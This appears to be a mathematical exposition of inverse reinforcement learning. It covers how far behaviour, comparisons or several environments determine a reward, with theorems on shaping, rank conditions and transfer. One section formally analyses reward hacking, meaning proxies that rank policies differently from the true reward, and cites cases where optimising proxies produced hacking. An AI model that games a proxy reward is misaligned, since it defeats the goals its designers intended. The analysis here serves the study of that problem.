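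In "s-rectangular" models, the worst case is chosen jointly for all actions in a state, and Blackwell-optimal policies may not exist even when the uncertainty set is a polyhedron. An optimal policy may have to randomise, with probabilities that can depend on γ. Suppose the uncertainty set has two extreme cases. In one, the first action leads to a reward of 1 and the second to nothing. In the other, the first leads to nothing and the second to a reward of 1 after an extra step. If an agent takes the first action with probability p, its worst-case return is the smaller of p and γ(1 − p), up to a common factor, which is largest at p = γ/(1 + γ). This is 0.474 at γ = 0.9 and 0.497 at γ = 0.99, and no value of p is optimal at two different discount factors. The optimal p still depends on γ after small enough changes to the rewards, so in this example an open set of rewards has no Blackwell-optimal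 policy.

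## Recovering a reward from behaviour in one environment

Almost every state–action reward has exactly one optimal policy, but every policy is optimal for many rewards. An observer who tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour therefore can't narrow the candidates to one, however much data there is, and the number that remain depends on what the observer sees.

### Rewards that produce the same data

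Skalse and colleagues treat a source of data as a function f that takes a reward R and returns what an observer would learn from unlimited data, such as the agent's policy or the probability that a person prefers one course of events to another. Two rewards are equivalent if f gives the same data for both. This divides the space of rewards into invariance classes, which together form the "invariance partition" of f. An observer who knows f can work out which class contains the true reward, but the data cannot distinguish between members of that class. The reward is identifiable if its class has only one member.

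Ambiguity among a class of rewards is harmless if they all lead to the same result in the intended application. For example, any reward with the right optimal policies is enough to compute an optimal policy.

### Changes that preserve behaviour

The best-known source of ambiguity is potential shaping, from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory that starts in s₀, the discounted additions are

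γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + …

All the potential terms cancel except −Φ(s₀). Trajectories from the same starting state therefore all gain or lose the same amount, so comparisons between policies do not change. Designers can use this to reward a learner for getting closer to a goal without changing which policies are optimal. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the idea to work by Porteus in 1975.

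For state–action rewards, shaping adds γP(· | s, a) · Φ − Φ(s). With v = −Φ, this is v(s) − γP(· | s, a) · v, the general form of a reward that makes every action optimal. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains why any addition that preserves the optimal policies of every reward has this form. Such an addition must preserve the optimal policies of the zero reward, under which every policy is optimal, so every policy is optimal under the addition alone.

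Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any addition other than potential shaping can make the optimal policy suboptimal unless one assumes more about the MDP. This result applies to additions that have to work without knowledge of the MDP. For one known reward in one known environment, many other changes leave the optimal policy unchanged. In the stop-or-wait problem with x = 8, y = 10 and γ = 0.9, raising y to 11 is not potential shaping, but the agent still waits.

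Skalse and colleagues use three other kinds of change to describe invariance classes:

- Redistribution over next states changes r(s, a, s′) but keeps its average for each state and action. If an action leads to two states with equal probability, one can add 5 to the reward for reaching one and subtract 5 from the other. Rewards of the form r(s, a) leave no room for this.
- Positive scaling multiplies the whole reward by a positive constant.
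- Optimality-preserving transformations include all the other changes. For state–action rewards, they replace the old reward with any reward of the form

r(s, a) = v(s) − γP(· | s, a) · v − g(s, a),

where v is arbitrary, g(s, a) is zero for every action that was optimal before, and g(s, a) is positive for every other action.

This is the formula for the cones of rewards, where v is the optimal value and g(s, a) is the loss from taking action a once in state s. It also helps show what different kinds of behaviour reveal about the reward.

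### What policies reveal

An optimal policy shows at most where g is zero. Skalse and colleagues prove that an optimal policy determines the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations if it gives every optimal action positive probability. Without this condition, an observer could not conclude that an action the agent never takes is worse than the ones it does take.

A Boltzmann-rational policy shows all of g. It takes each action with probability proportional to e^(−βg(s, a)), where β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. In each state the most likely action has g = 0, so

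g(s, a) = (1/β) ln [π(best action | s) / π(a | s)].

The policy contains no information about v, so it determines a state–action reward only up to potential shaping, and a transition reward up to shaping and redistribution.

The answer is the same for an entropy-regularised policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that the rewards for which π is optimal with an entropy bonus of weight λ are exactly

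r(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γP(· | s, a) · v,

with one reward for each choice of v. To check that every v works, substitute this reward into the regularised Bellman equation,

V(s) = λ ln Σ exp{[r(s, a) + γP(· | s, a) · V]/λ},

where the sum runs over actions. Setting V = v turns the right-hand side into v(s) + λ ln Σ π(a | s), which is v(s) because the probabilities add up to 1. The equation has only one solution, so v is the optimal value and π is the optimal policy.

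The simplest choice is v = 0, which gives the reward λ ln π(a | s). *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this log-policy reward, with λ = 1, as a representative of the class. With this reward, every state has value zero, so the agent gains nothing by planning ahead. An agent that considered only its immediate reward and entropy bonus would behave the same way. Observing behaviour in one environment is therefore not enough to tell a far-sighted agent from a short-sighted one with a different reward. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume the agent is short-sighted.

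In practice, observers see trajectories and have to infer the policy from them. Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised agents try every action, so an observer with unlimited trajectories can learn their policy in every reachable state. An optimal agent may leave some states unvisited, and the rewards there can vary widely but not without limit. In the stop-or-wait problem, if the agent stops at x = 8 and all rewards other than x and y are zero, the observer never sees Later, but y can be at most 8/0.9, or about 8.9, because a higher payment would have made waiting better.

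*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for entropy-regularised agents to infinite state and action spaces, over a fixed number of steps. In this setting, the agent's trajectories determine the reward up to shaping and changes in situations that the agent encounters with probability zero. Sets of such situations are called null sets, but the null sets in theorems about almost every reward are sets of reward functions.

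### What comparisons reveal

Another way to learn a reward is to ask people which of two trajectories they prefer. Suppose that a person prefers trajectory 2 to trajectory 1 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(G₂ − G₁))),

where G₁ and G₂ are the discounted total rewards, or returns. If the person can also compare fragments of trajectories, one of the options can be an empty fragment, whose return is zero. Comparing it with a single transition gives that transition's reward directly, as (1/β) ln [p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of preferring the transition. With β = 1, a transition that the person prefers 73% of the time has a reward of about 1. Noisy comparisons of fragments therefore determine the reward of every possible transition exactly.

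Comparisons of full trajectories from the starting states reveal only differences between returns. They leave the reward ambiguous up to shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and give no information about the rewards for transitions that the agent can never reach.

Comparisons from a person who sometimes makes mistakes reveal more about the reward than perfect comparisons, which show only which of two returns is higher. The frequency of mistakes also shows how far apart the returns are. This advantage depends on having unlimited data and knowing the exact form of the noise. If β is unknown, the comparisons determine only the product of β and the reward, so the reward's scale cannot be recovered.

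A noiseless ranking of fragments narrows down the reward more in some MDPs than in others. In one example from Skalse and colleagues, a single state has two actions, with rewards 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the second action once is as good as taking the first twice, and this tie fixes the ratio between the rewards, so only their scale remains unknown. In another example, only one transition has a nonzero reward, and any positive reward for it gives the same ranking. For full trajectories, they prove only a lower bound on the ambiguity.

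A noiseless ranking may not even be enough to find an optimal policy. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives either 3 or 0 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average. Replacing 3 with 1.5 makes the safe action better but does not change the ranking of the three outcomes. Rankings of lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories, avoid this problem because they determine returns up to a positive scale and a constant, by the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem. This fixes the reward on reachable transitions up to positive scaling and shaping with a Φ that has the same value at every starting state.

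The table summarises these results for state–action rewards when every state is reachable and the amount of noise is known. The last column gives the dimension of the invariance class in the stop-or-wait problem with γ = 0.9, x = 8, y = 10 and w = z = 0, where the reward space has four dimensions.

| Data | Reward determined up to | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| All optimal policies | optimality-preserving transformations | 4 |
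| Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised policy | shaping | 3 |
| Returns of full trajectories | shaping with Φ = 0 at the start | 2 |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | nothing (exactly determined) | 0 |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | shaping with equal Φ at all starting states | 3 |
| Noiseless ranking of fragments | depends on the MDP, but always includes scaling | 2 |
| Noiseless ranking of full trajectories | at least scaling, and shaping with equal Φ at all starting states | 4 |
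| Ranking of lotteries | scaling, and shaping with equal Φ at all starting states | 4 |

### The size of the classes

These theorems hold for every reward function, including those with ties. The qualifier "almost every" matters only when we ask how large the invariance classes are.

If k of the m state–action pairs in an MDP with n states are optimal, the state–action rewards with the same optimal actions form a class of dimension n + m − k. Each reward in the class is determined by n free numbers in v and one positive number in g for each of the m − k suboptimal pairs. If the optimal policy is unique, then k = n and the class has the full dimension m. In that case, it is the interior of a cone and has infinite volume.

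Almost every reward, in the sense of both measure and category, has a unique optimal policy. For these rewards, optimal behaviour does not identify the reward even approximately. In an MDP with ten states and four actions per state, the reward consists of 40 real numbers, but the observer learns only which of the 1,048,576 deterministic policies is optimal.

For a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised policy, g is known exactly and only v is free, so the class is an n-dimensional affine subspace whatever the reward. Cao and colleagues count the dimensions as follows. With |S| states and |A| actions in each, the reward has |S||A| numbers. The policy has |S|(|A| − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves |S| numbers undetermined. In the example with 40 rewards, the policy gives 30 equations and leaves 10 free dimensions.

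If any state has a choice of actions, n is smaller than m, so the class is null and nowhere dense. This narrows down the reward more than an open cone would, but the remaining ambiguity is not negligible. Every reward belongs to such a class, so the class's zero volume is no reason for the observer to dismiss its other members. The class is also unbounded in n directions.

The number of free dimensions depends on the domain of the reward. For transition rewards, redistribution adds n − 1 free dimensions for each state–action pair, so the class has dimension n + m(n − 1) out of mn. With ten states and 40 pairs, that is 370 out of 400. For state rewards, shaping with a potential Φ is possible only if γP(· | s, a) · Φ − Φ(s) is the same for every action in s. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), a regularised policy determines a state reward up to an additive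 constant if and only if constant potentials are the only ones with this property. The stop-or-wait problem does not meet this condition, because every Φ that is equal in Later and End has the property, including non-constant ones.

With all four rewards free in the stop-or-wait problem, waiting is better than stopping by

D = w − x + γ(y − z).

An optimal agent's behaviour reveals only the sign of D, so half of the four-dimensional reward space remains possible. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 waits with probability 1/(1 + e^(−D)). If the observer sees it wait 73.1% of the time, then D = 1 and the reward lies on a three-dimensional hyperplane. At γ = 0.9, this hyperplane contains the reward with x = 8, y = 10 and w = z = 0, the reward that gives 1 for waiting and 0 otherwise, and the reward that gives −1 for stopping and 0 otherwise. The observer therefore cannot tell whether the agent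 wants the payment in Later, enjoys waiting for its own sake or dislikes stopping.

Potential shaping connects these explanations. Setting Φ to the optimal values (9 in Start, 10 in Later and 0 in End) turns the original reward into the one that only penalises stopping, which puts all the reward at the moment of decision.

### Excluding the zero reward

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. The zero reward is always one of them, since it makes every policy optimal. An inference method needs some way to avoid such trivial solutions, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes.

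Whenever some state has a choice of actions, the rewards that make every policy optimal form a null set, so excluding them does not reduce the volume of candidate rewards. Excluding every reward with a tie also removes only a null set. For an observed deterministic policy π, this leaves the open interior of its cone, which has the same volume as the full cone.

The exclusion does achieve something. Every remaining reward has π as its only optimal policy, so an agent that optimises any of them in the same environment will behave like the original. But it barely narrows down the reward. If r makes π uniquely optimal, so does r/1000, so the remaining candidates include rewards arbitrarily close to zero. They also include the reward that gives 1 for each action that π takes and 0 for every other action. (Cao and colleagues suggest that these bonuses could be any positive numbers, but they cannot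 differ too much between states. An agent that gets 0.01 per step for staying in Left and 100 per step for staying in Right should leave Left.)

Choosing a single reward from the cone requires a further rule. According to Cao and colleagues, Ng and Russell choose the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. The rewards must be bounded, because doubling a reward doubles the separation. In the stop-or-wait problem with each of the four rewards between −1 and 1, the largest value of D is 3.8, at w = y = 1 and x = z = −1. The original reward, scaled down to x = 0.8 and y = 1 with w = z = 0, gives D = 0.1. Both rewards make the agent wait, so the rule is the only reason to choose the first.

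### Rewards that rank all policies alike

A reward determines the best policy and also ranks all the others, which matters when training stops before reaching the optimum. Assume a fixed distribution over starting states from which every state is reachable, and let J(π) be the expected return of policy π.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that two rewards give the same ranking of all policies if and only if they differ by potential shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. For state–action rewards, the set of rewards that give the same ranking as a given reward therefore has dimension n + 1, or n if the given reward makes all policies equally good. Like the other invariance theorems, this one holds for every reward.

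The problem with the states Left and Right shows how the classes are related. Up to shaping, each reward is a point (p, q) in the plane, where p and q are the advantages of moving from Left and from Right, relative to the policy that always stays. A regularised policy determines the point. A ranking of all policies determines the ray from the origin through the point. A unique optimal policy determines only which of four sectors contains the point.

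*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that an observer with the right model of the agent can thus recover the full ranking from a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised policy. An optimal policy does not contain enough information for this.

### When a proxy never disagrees

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when it is safe to train an agent on a proxy, a reward that stands in for the true one. They call two rewards hackable if, for some policies π and π′, one reward ranks π strictly above π′ and the other ranks π strictly below π′. Otherwise the rewards are unhackable. A trivial reward gives all policies the same value, so it is unhackable with every reward.

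A proxy made by leaving things out of the true reward can still be hackable. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can't randomise which rooms it cleans, but hackable if it can. Cleaning only the attic with probability one half, and otherwise nothing, scores 0.5 on both rewards, while always cleaning only the kitchen scores 1 on the true reward and 0 on the proxy.

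**Theorem (Skalse, Howe and colleagues).** If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable over all stationary policies, including randomised ones, they rank all policies identically.

*Proof.* The occupancies of policies are the non-negative lists of m numbers that satisfy n independent balance equations. Differences between occupancies therefore lie in a space of m − n dimensions. Take a policy that gives every action positive probability. All entries of its occupancy μ are positive, so any small enough step from μ within this space gives the occupancy of another policy.

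Let c₁ and c₂ be the projections of the two rewards onto this space. Neither is zero, because the rewards are non-trivial. Suppose that they point in different directions, and take a small step from μ along

d = c₁/|c₁| − c₂/|c₂|.

The change in value under the first reward is proportional to c₁ · d, which is positive, and under the second to c₂ · d, which is negative. The two rewards disagree about this pair of policies, so they are hackable. If they are unhackable, c₂ must therefore be a positive multiple of c₁. All differences in value under the two rewards then have the same sign, and the rankings are identical. ∎

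The original proof applies more generally to any set of policies that contains an open set, so it does not help to consider only policies within some ε > 0 of optimal, or only nearly deterministic ones.

**Corollary.** Fix a non-trivial state–action reward r, and suppose that m − n is at least 2. Almost every state–action reward, in both senses, ranks some pair of policies differently from r.

*Proof.* By the theorem, a reward that never disagrees with r is either trivial or ranks all policies as r does. In both cases it equals kr plus a shaping term, for some k ≥ 0. All such rewards lie in a subspace of dimension n + 1, which is smaller than m. This subspace is closed, null and nowhere dense. ∎

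The condition on m − n means that policies differ in more than one dimension. In the stop-or-wait problem, m − n = 1, and two rewards rank every pair of policies the same way whenever D has the same sign for both, so half of all proxies rank policies exactly as the true reward does. In the problem with Left and Right, m − n = 2, so the corollary applies, but only if rewards can depend on the action. State rewards lie on a single diagonal line in the (p, q) plane, and any two on the same side of the origin rank all policies identically.

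The result also depends on including randomised policies. With any finite set of policies, a reward that gives them all different values can change slightly without altering their ranking, so an open set of proxies produces the same ranking. For the four deterministic policies in the problem with Left and Right, Skalse, Howe and colleagues find that 12 of the 24 strict rankings are possible at γ = 0.5. Each corresponds to an open sector of the (p, q) plane. On the edge of a sector, two policies tie that are strictly ranked inside it. A proxy on the edge is therefore unhackable with respect to a true reward inside the sector, but not equivalent to it. They prove that such proxies exist for every finite set of policies with at least two different occupancies.

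### How much a proxy disagrees

The corollary doesn't show how large the disagreement is. It doesn't distinguish −r, which reverses every strict ranking, from a tiny perturbation of r. If the proxy and true rewards differ by at most ε everywhere, each policy's value changes by at most ε/(1 − γ). Switching to a policy with higher proxy value can then lower the true value by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.02 for ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.9.

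Fully optimising a hackable proxy can be harmless. In the (p, q) plane, the points (−1, −1) and (−1, −1.01) lie on different rays, so the corresponding rewards rank some randomised policies differently. But both points lie in the same sector, so always staying is the only optimal policy for both rewards.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The corollary supports the claim that they are hackable when errors in the learned reward have a density, but it does not follow that they cannot be safely optimised. Skalse, Howe and colleagues themselves describe their definition as arguably too strict and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They cite nine settings with hand-made proxies from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), and optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of them. The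 definition also counts behaviours that score badly on the proxy but well on the true reward, which an agent is unlikely to find by optimising the proxy.

One way to get a more useful guarantee is to compare fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a result under which the proxy and the true reward are unhackable for just two policies, the optimal policy for a repaired proxy and a reference policy. Another way is to measure how far apart two rewards are. To do this, *STARC* (2023) first replaces each reward with a standard representative that shaping and redistribution do not affect, and then removes differences of scale. The resulting distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically. In the (p, q) plane, it measures how far apart two rays are, which the corollary does not determine.

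## Recovering a reward from several environments and using it in new ones

An observer who watches one regularised agent in the stop-or-wait problem cannot tell whether it wants the payment in Later, enjoys waiting or dislikes stopping. Watching the same agent at a second discount factor settles the question. Take x = 8, y = 10, w = z = 0 and an entropy bonus of weight 1. At γ = 0.9 the agent waits 73.1% of the time, which tells the observer that

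w − x + 0.9(y − z) = 1.

At γ = 0.5 it waits only 4.7% of the time, so w − x + 0.5(y − z) = −3. Solving the equations together gives y − z = 10 and w − x = −8. The immediate reward for waiting is 8 less than for stopping, so the agent must be waiting for the reward in Later.

The rewards are still not fully determined, because adding one number to both rewards in Start, and another to the rewards in Later and End, changes neither difference. A third discount factor would not help, because the agent's choice always depends on the same two differences. But if the transitions changed so that waiting returned the agent to Start, we could also recover x − z from its policy, and only a constant added to all four rewards would stay unknown.

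### The rank condition

Suppose that two entropy-regularised agents share a state–action reward r. The observer knows their policies π₀ and π₁, their transition probabilities P₀ and P₁, their discount factors γ₀ and γ₁, and the weight λ of the entropy bonus. Recall that a policy π and the agent's values v together fix the reward as λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γP(· | s, a) · v. Setting the two agents' expressions equal, with values v₀ and v₁, eliminates the reward:

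[v₀(s) − γ₀P₀(· | s, a) · v₀] − [v₁(s) − γ₁P₁(· | s, a) · v₁] = λ ln [π₁(a | s)/π₀(a | s)].

Each state–action pair gives one such equation, so there are m linear equations in 2n unknown values. Let P₀ and P₁ be written as m-by-n matrices, and let E be the m-by-n matrix that maps v to the vector with entry v(s) for each pair (s, a). The coefficient matrix is then [E − γ₀P₀, −(E − γ₁P₁)].

The solution is never unique, because adding a constant c to every reward raises v₀ by c/(1 − γ₀) and v₁ by c/(1 − γ₁) but changes neither policy. The rank is therefore at most 2n − 1, and if it equals 2n − 1, the observer can determine the reward up to an additive constant.

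**Theorem.** Two entropy-regularised policies determine their common state–action reward up to an additive constant if and only if the matrix [E − γ₀P₀, E − γ₁P₁] has rank 2n − 1.

Cao and colleagues proved that two policies are enough when the environments are "value-distinguishing", meaning that the equations with zero on the right-hand side have only constant solutions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into the rank condition, which a computer can check, and proved that it is also necessary. The theorem holds for every reward.

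Observing one policy narrows the reward down to the set r + U, where U is the n-dimensional subspace of shaping terms v(s) − γP(· | s, a) · v. Observing policies in two environments, with subspaces U₀ and U₁, narrows it to r + (U₀ ∩ U₁). The same v usually produces different shaping terms under different transitions, so a change of reward that has no effect on behaviour in one environment can alter it in the other. Both subspaces contain the constant rewards, and under the rank condition they share nothing else.

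The equations can also show that the assumption of a shared reward is false. When the rank is 2n − 1, a common reward exists only if the two policies' log-probabilities satisfy m − 2n + 1 linear relations. With ten states and four actions per state, there are 21 such relations, and two agents with unrelated rewards would almost certainly violate them.

These results depend on the agents being regularised. For almost every reward, an ordinary optimal agent has a unique optimal policy in each environment, so the rewards compatible with that policy form an open cone. The intersection of finitely many such cones is open and contains the true reward, so finitely many environments cannot determine the reward, even up to scale and a constant. An observer can still shrink the region by choosing environments well, and Cao and colleagues cite work by Amin and Singh that recovers a state reward this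 way, up to scale and a constant.

### Almost every pair of environments

Since the theorem covers every reward, "almost every" can only describe the environments.

**Proposition.** Fix the number of actions in each state and two discount factors strictly between 0 and 1. If m < 2n − 1, the rank condition never holds. Otherwise, it holds for all pairs of transition laws outside a closed, nowhere dense set of measure zero.

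*Proof.* A matrix with m rows has rank at most m, which proves the first claim. For the second, the rank is 2n − 1 when some square block of 2n − 1 rows and columns has a nonzero determinant. Each of these determinants, called minors, is a polynomial in the transition probabilities. A polynomial that is nonzero at one point vanishes only on a closed set of zero volume, which contains no ball. (Volume is measured over the free probabilities, n − 1 for each state–action pair.) So it is enough to find one pair of environments for which the rank is 2n − 1.

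In the first environment, let every action leave the state unchanged. The shaping terms are then (1 − γ₀)v₀(s), the same for all actions in s. In the second, let one action in each state lead to state 1, and let the other m − n actions, between them, lead to each of the other n − 1 states at least once. There are enough actions for this because m is at least 2n − 1. A shaping term of the second environment has the form v₁(s) − γ₁v₁(s′), where s′ is the next state. If it also belongs to the first environment, it is the same for all actions in s, so v₁ takes the same value at every state that the agent can reach from s in one step. State 1 is always among these, so v₁ is constant. ∎

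The condition on m holds whenever every state has at least two actions. The stop-or-wait problem has m = 4 and 2n − 1 = 5, so two versions of it are never enough.

Neither paper proves a result of this kind. Cao and colleagues compare the numbers of equations and unknowns and remark that two environments are "typically sufficient". Rolland and colleagues generated random transition matrices with 18 states and 5 actions, and found rank 35 (2 × 18 − 1) for all 100 seeds. The proposition explains this result, because matrices drawn from a distribution with a density have the required rank with probability 1.

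The proposition does not establish whether the rank condition holds in a particular structured environment, so each one has to be checked directly. Rolland and colleagues checked a grid of 100 squares in which the agent moves to a random neighbouring square with probability 0.4 in one version and 0.2 in the other. The condition holds even with γ = 0.9 in both versions.

Changing only the discount factor can also be enough. If the transitions are the same, a shaping term common to both agents satisfies

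v₀(s) − v₁(s) = P(· | s, a) · u, where u = γ₀v₀ − γ₁v₁.

The left-hand side does not depend on the action, so [P(· | s, a) − P(· | s, b)] · u = 0 for any two actions a and b in the same state. If these differences between transition rows have rank n − 1, u must be constant. Then v₀ − v₁ is also constant, and because γ₀ and γ₁ differ, v₀ and v₁ are each constant. Rolland and colleagues prove that this rank condition is also necessary.

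A ring of n states in which the agent can stay or move on to the next state meets this condition, because u(s) = u(next state) all the way round makes u constant. The problem with Left and Right is a ring of two. With rewards a and b for staying in and moving from Left, and c and d for the same actions in Right, the advantages p and q of moving satisfy

(1 − γ)p = (b − a) + γ(c − b),

(1 − γ)q = (d − c) + γ(a − d).

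We can recover only p and q from a regularised policy at one discount factor. With policies at two discount factors, we can separate the terms that contain γ from the others and so recover all the differences between the four rewards.

### Variables that the agent cannot influence

Many realistic environments fall into the null set that the proposition excludes. Suppose part of the state is an exogenous variable such as the weather, whose next value depends on its current value but not on the agent or the rest of the state. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is then enough to identify the reward up to a constant, even if the weather follows different probabilities in each expert's environment.

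To see why, let v depend only on the weather e, and let K(e′ | e) be the probability that weather e′ follows e. The shaping term is

v(e) − γ Σ K(e′ | e) v(e′),

which also depends only on the weather. Since I − γK is invertible, a suitable v produces any function of the weather we like, in every environment. An agent that receives a bonus on sunny days behaves exactly like one that does not, because nothing it does can bring out the sun.

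One of the paper's examples is a standard model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. With 400 states, the rank condition requires a rank of 799, but two versions of the model give only 552. This leaves 248 dimensions of ambiguity, many more than the 20 that the 20 productivity levels alone account for. But if the observer already knows that the reward is a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the two experts determine the weights exactly.

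Predicting behaviour in a new environment requires less than identifying the reward. The observed experts are enough if every change of reward consistent with their behaviour is also a shaping term in the new environment, and so doesn't affect behaviour there. Rolland and colleagues express this as a second rank condition, and prove that if it fails, some reward compatible with all the experts leads to a suboptimal policy in the new environment. The firm example meets this condition when the new environment is a third version with much more volatile productivity. In a 400-state grid with wind, four experts who face different wind probabilities are enough to predict optimal behaviour under any other wind probabilities, although they don't identify the reward.

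### Small errors and nearly parallel subspaces

Real observers see a finite number of choices, so they can find only a reward under which the experts are nearly optimal. The rank condition is then a poor guide to whether that reward will work in a new environment. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows this with an example that has states 0 and 1, actions 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and an entropy bonus of weight 1. The true reward is 1 per step in state 1 and 0 in state 0.

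In the first expert's environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the second expert's environment, this probability is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it to 0.25 + δ. Suppose the observer infers the negative of the true reward. The first expert's actions have no effect, so it chooses at random, which is optimal under either reward. The second expert is nearly optimal under the negative reward when δ is small. At δ = 0.01, it takes action 1 in state 0 about 50.2% of the time, while an agent with the negative reward would take it about 49.8% of the time. Telling the two apart with 95% confidence takes more than 100,000 observed choices.

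The rank condition still holds for every positive δ. After a simplification that leaves the shaping subspaces unchanged, one of the minors equals δγ(1 − γ). As in the proof of the proposition, this is a polynomial that is zero only at δ = 0, but at δ = 0.01 it is just 0.0009.

The mistake becomes expensive in a new environment where action 0 keeps the agent in state 0 and everything else leads to state 1, which it then never leaves. An agent with the true reward stays in state 0 with probability 0.21 per step, and one with the negative reward with probability 0.96. From a random starting state, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report that the wrong reward costs about 4.81, out of an optimal value of about 16.2 including entropy bonuses. (Their printed formula for the new environment seems to contain a misprint. The version described here reproduces the reported loss.)

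At δ = 0, the two experts' environments have the same shaping subspace, consisting of all rewards that ignore the action, even though the chance of state 0 is 75% in one and about 25% in the other. The relevant difference between environments is in the effects of the actions. Cao and colleagues had already warned that the equations need to be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data should not produce large errors in the solution.

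Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with the principal angles between two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest such angle between vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. Shaping subspaces all contain the constants, so the first principal angle between any two of them is zero. The second, θ, is positive exactly when the rank condition holds.

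Suppose that each expert loses at most ε under the learned reward. Their theorem states that, in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, an agent trained on the learned reward then loses at most

ε / [ησ sin²(θ/2)]

under the true one. The positive constants η and σ depend on the regulariser, the discount factor and the range of rewards, among other things. The proof shows that each expert confines the learned reward to a thin slab around r + U. If two slabs cross at a small angle, their overlap extends a long way, to a distance proportional to 1/sin(θ/2).

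In the example with δ = 0.01, θ is about 0.37 degrees and 1/sin²(θ/2) is about 98,000. At δ = 0.75, the largest possible value, θ is about 36 degrees and the factor falls to 11. For an entropy bonus of weight τ and rewards of size at most R, the bound also contains the factor e^(2R/(τ(1 − γ))), which is about 485 million for R = τ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe their results as sufficient conditions for the worst case, and show that a different regulariser, the Tsallis entropy, avoids the exponential factor.

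Their experiments support the qualitative claim. They learned rewards from two experts in a grid, one with a north wind and one with an east wind. They then tested these rewards in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but rearranged actions. Stronger winds increased θ and improved transfer to both new environments.

A reward learned from one expert can also transfer, but only to similar environments. The largest principal angle between the old and new shaping subspaces must be small, so that a reward change with little effect in the old environment also has little effect in the new one.

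### Rewards that depend on the next state

Transfer is much harder when the reward can depend on the next state. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B, each with probability 0.5, and the true reward is 0 either way. A learner that sees only the agent's policy could just as well infer a reward of 50 for reaching A and −50 for reaching B, since these also average 0. If the probabilities in a new environment are 0.6 and 0.4, the learned reward for this action averages 10, while the true reward is still 0.

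**Theorem (Skalse and colleagues).** Let P and Q be two transition laws, let r be a transition reward, and let L(s, a) be any number for each state s and action a. Then there is a transition reward r′ that has the same average as r under P for every state and action, and has average L(s, a) under Q for every state and action where P and Q differ.

*Proof.* Fix s and a, and let p and q be the two lists of next-state probabilities. They are different and each adds up to 1, so neither is a multiple of the other. The two equations r′ · p = r · p and r′ · q = L(s, a) therefore have a common solution. ∎

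As Skalse and colleagues point out, the learned reward is then essentially unconstrained wherever the transitions have changed. This applies to all data computable from the long-run value of each action, including every kind of policy discussed so far. Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments are an exception, because they determine the reward for each possible transition separately. But they give no information about the reward for a transition that was impossible during learning and becomes possible later.

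The theorem puts no limit on the size of r′. If the probabilities change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.51 and 0.49, an average of 10 under the new probabilities requires rewards of 500 and −500. When all rewards lie between −M and M, the average for an action can be wrong by at most 2M times the total change in its next-state probabilities. In this example, with M = 1, the error is at most 0.04. So a small change of environment is safe for a learner that knows a reasonable bound on the reward.

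Additional environments narrow down a transition reward more slowly than a state–action reward. With ten states and four actions per state, a transition reward has 400 numbers, and each regularised policy gives only 30 equations. If all the agents have the same discount factor, potential shaping with any Φ adds the same γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a transition in every environment, so no choice of environments can rule it out. This ambiguity has 10 dimensions and is harmless as long as the discount factor stays the same. Removing the remaining ambiguity takes 390 equations, so at least 13 environments, whereas two are generically enough for a state–action reward.

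### What optimal actions reveal about the environment

Batra asks the reverse question of how much the optimal actions for every reward reveal about unknown transition probabilities. When rewards depend on the state and action, the answer again depends only on the shaping subspace U, since two transition laws with the same γ give the same optimal actions for every such reward exactly when their shaping subspaces are equal.

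One direction is immediate because U is the set of rewards for which every action is optimal. For the other, each reward in a policy's cone is a member of U minus a loss g(s, a), which is never negative and is zero for the policy's own actions. These conditions on g do not involve the transitions, so U alone determines the cone.

Batra expresses the result as an explicit formula. The laws P and Q are equivalent if and only if there is an invertible n-by-n matrix L, with rows that add up to 1, such that

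Q(· | s, a) = [P(· | s, a) + (1/γ)(row s of L − I)] L⁻¹

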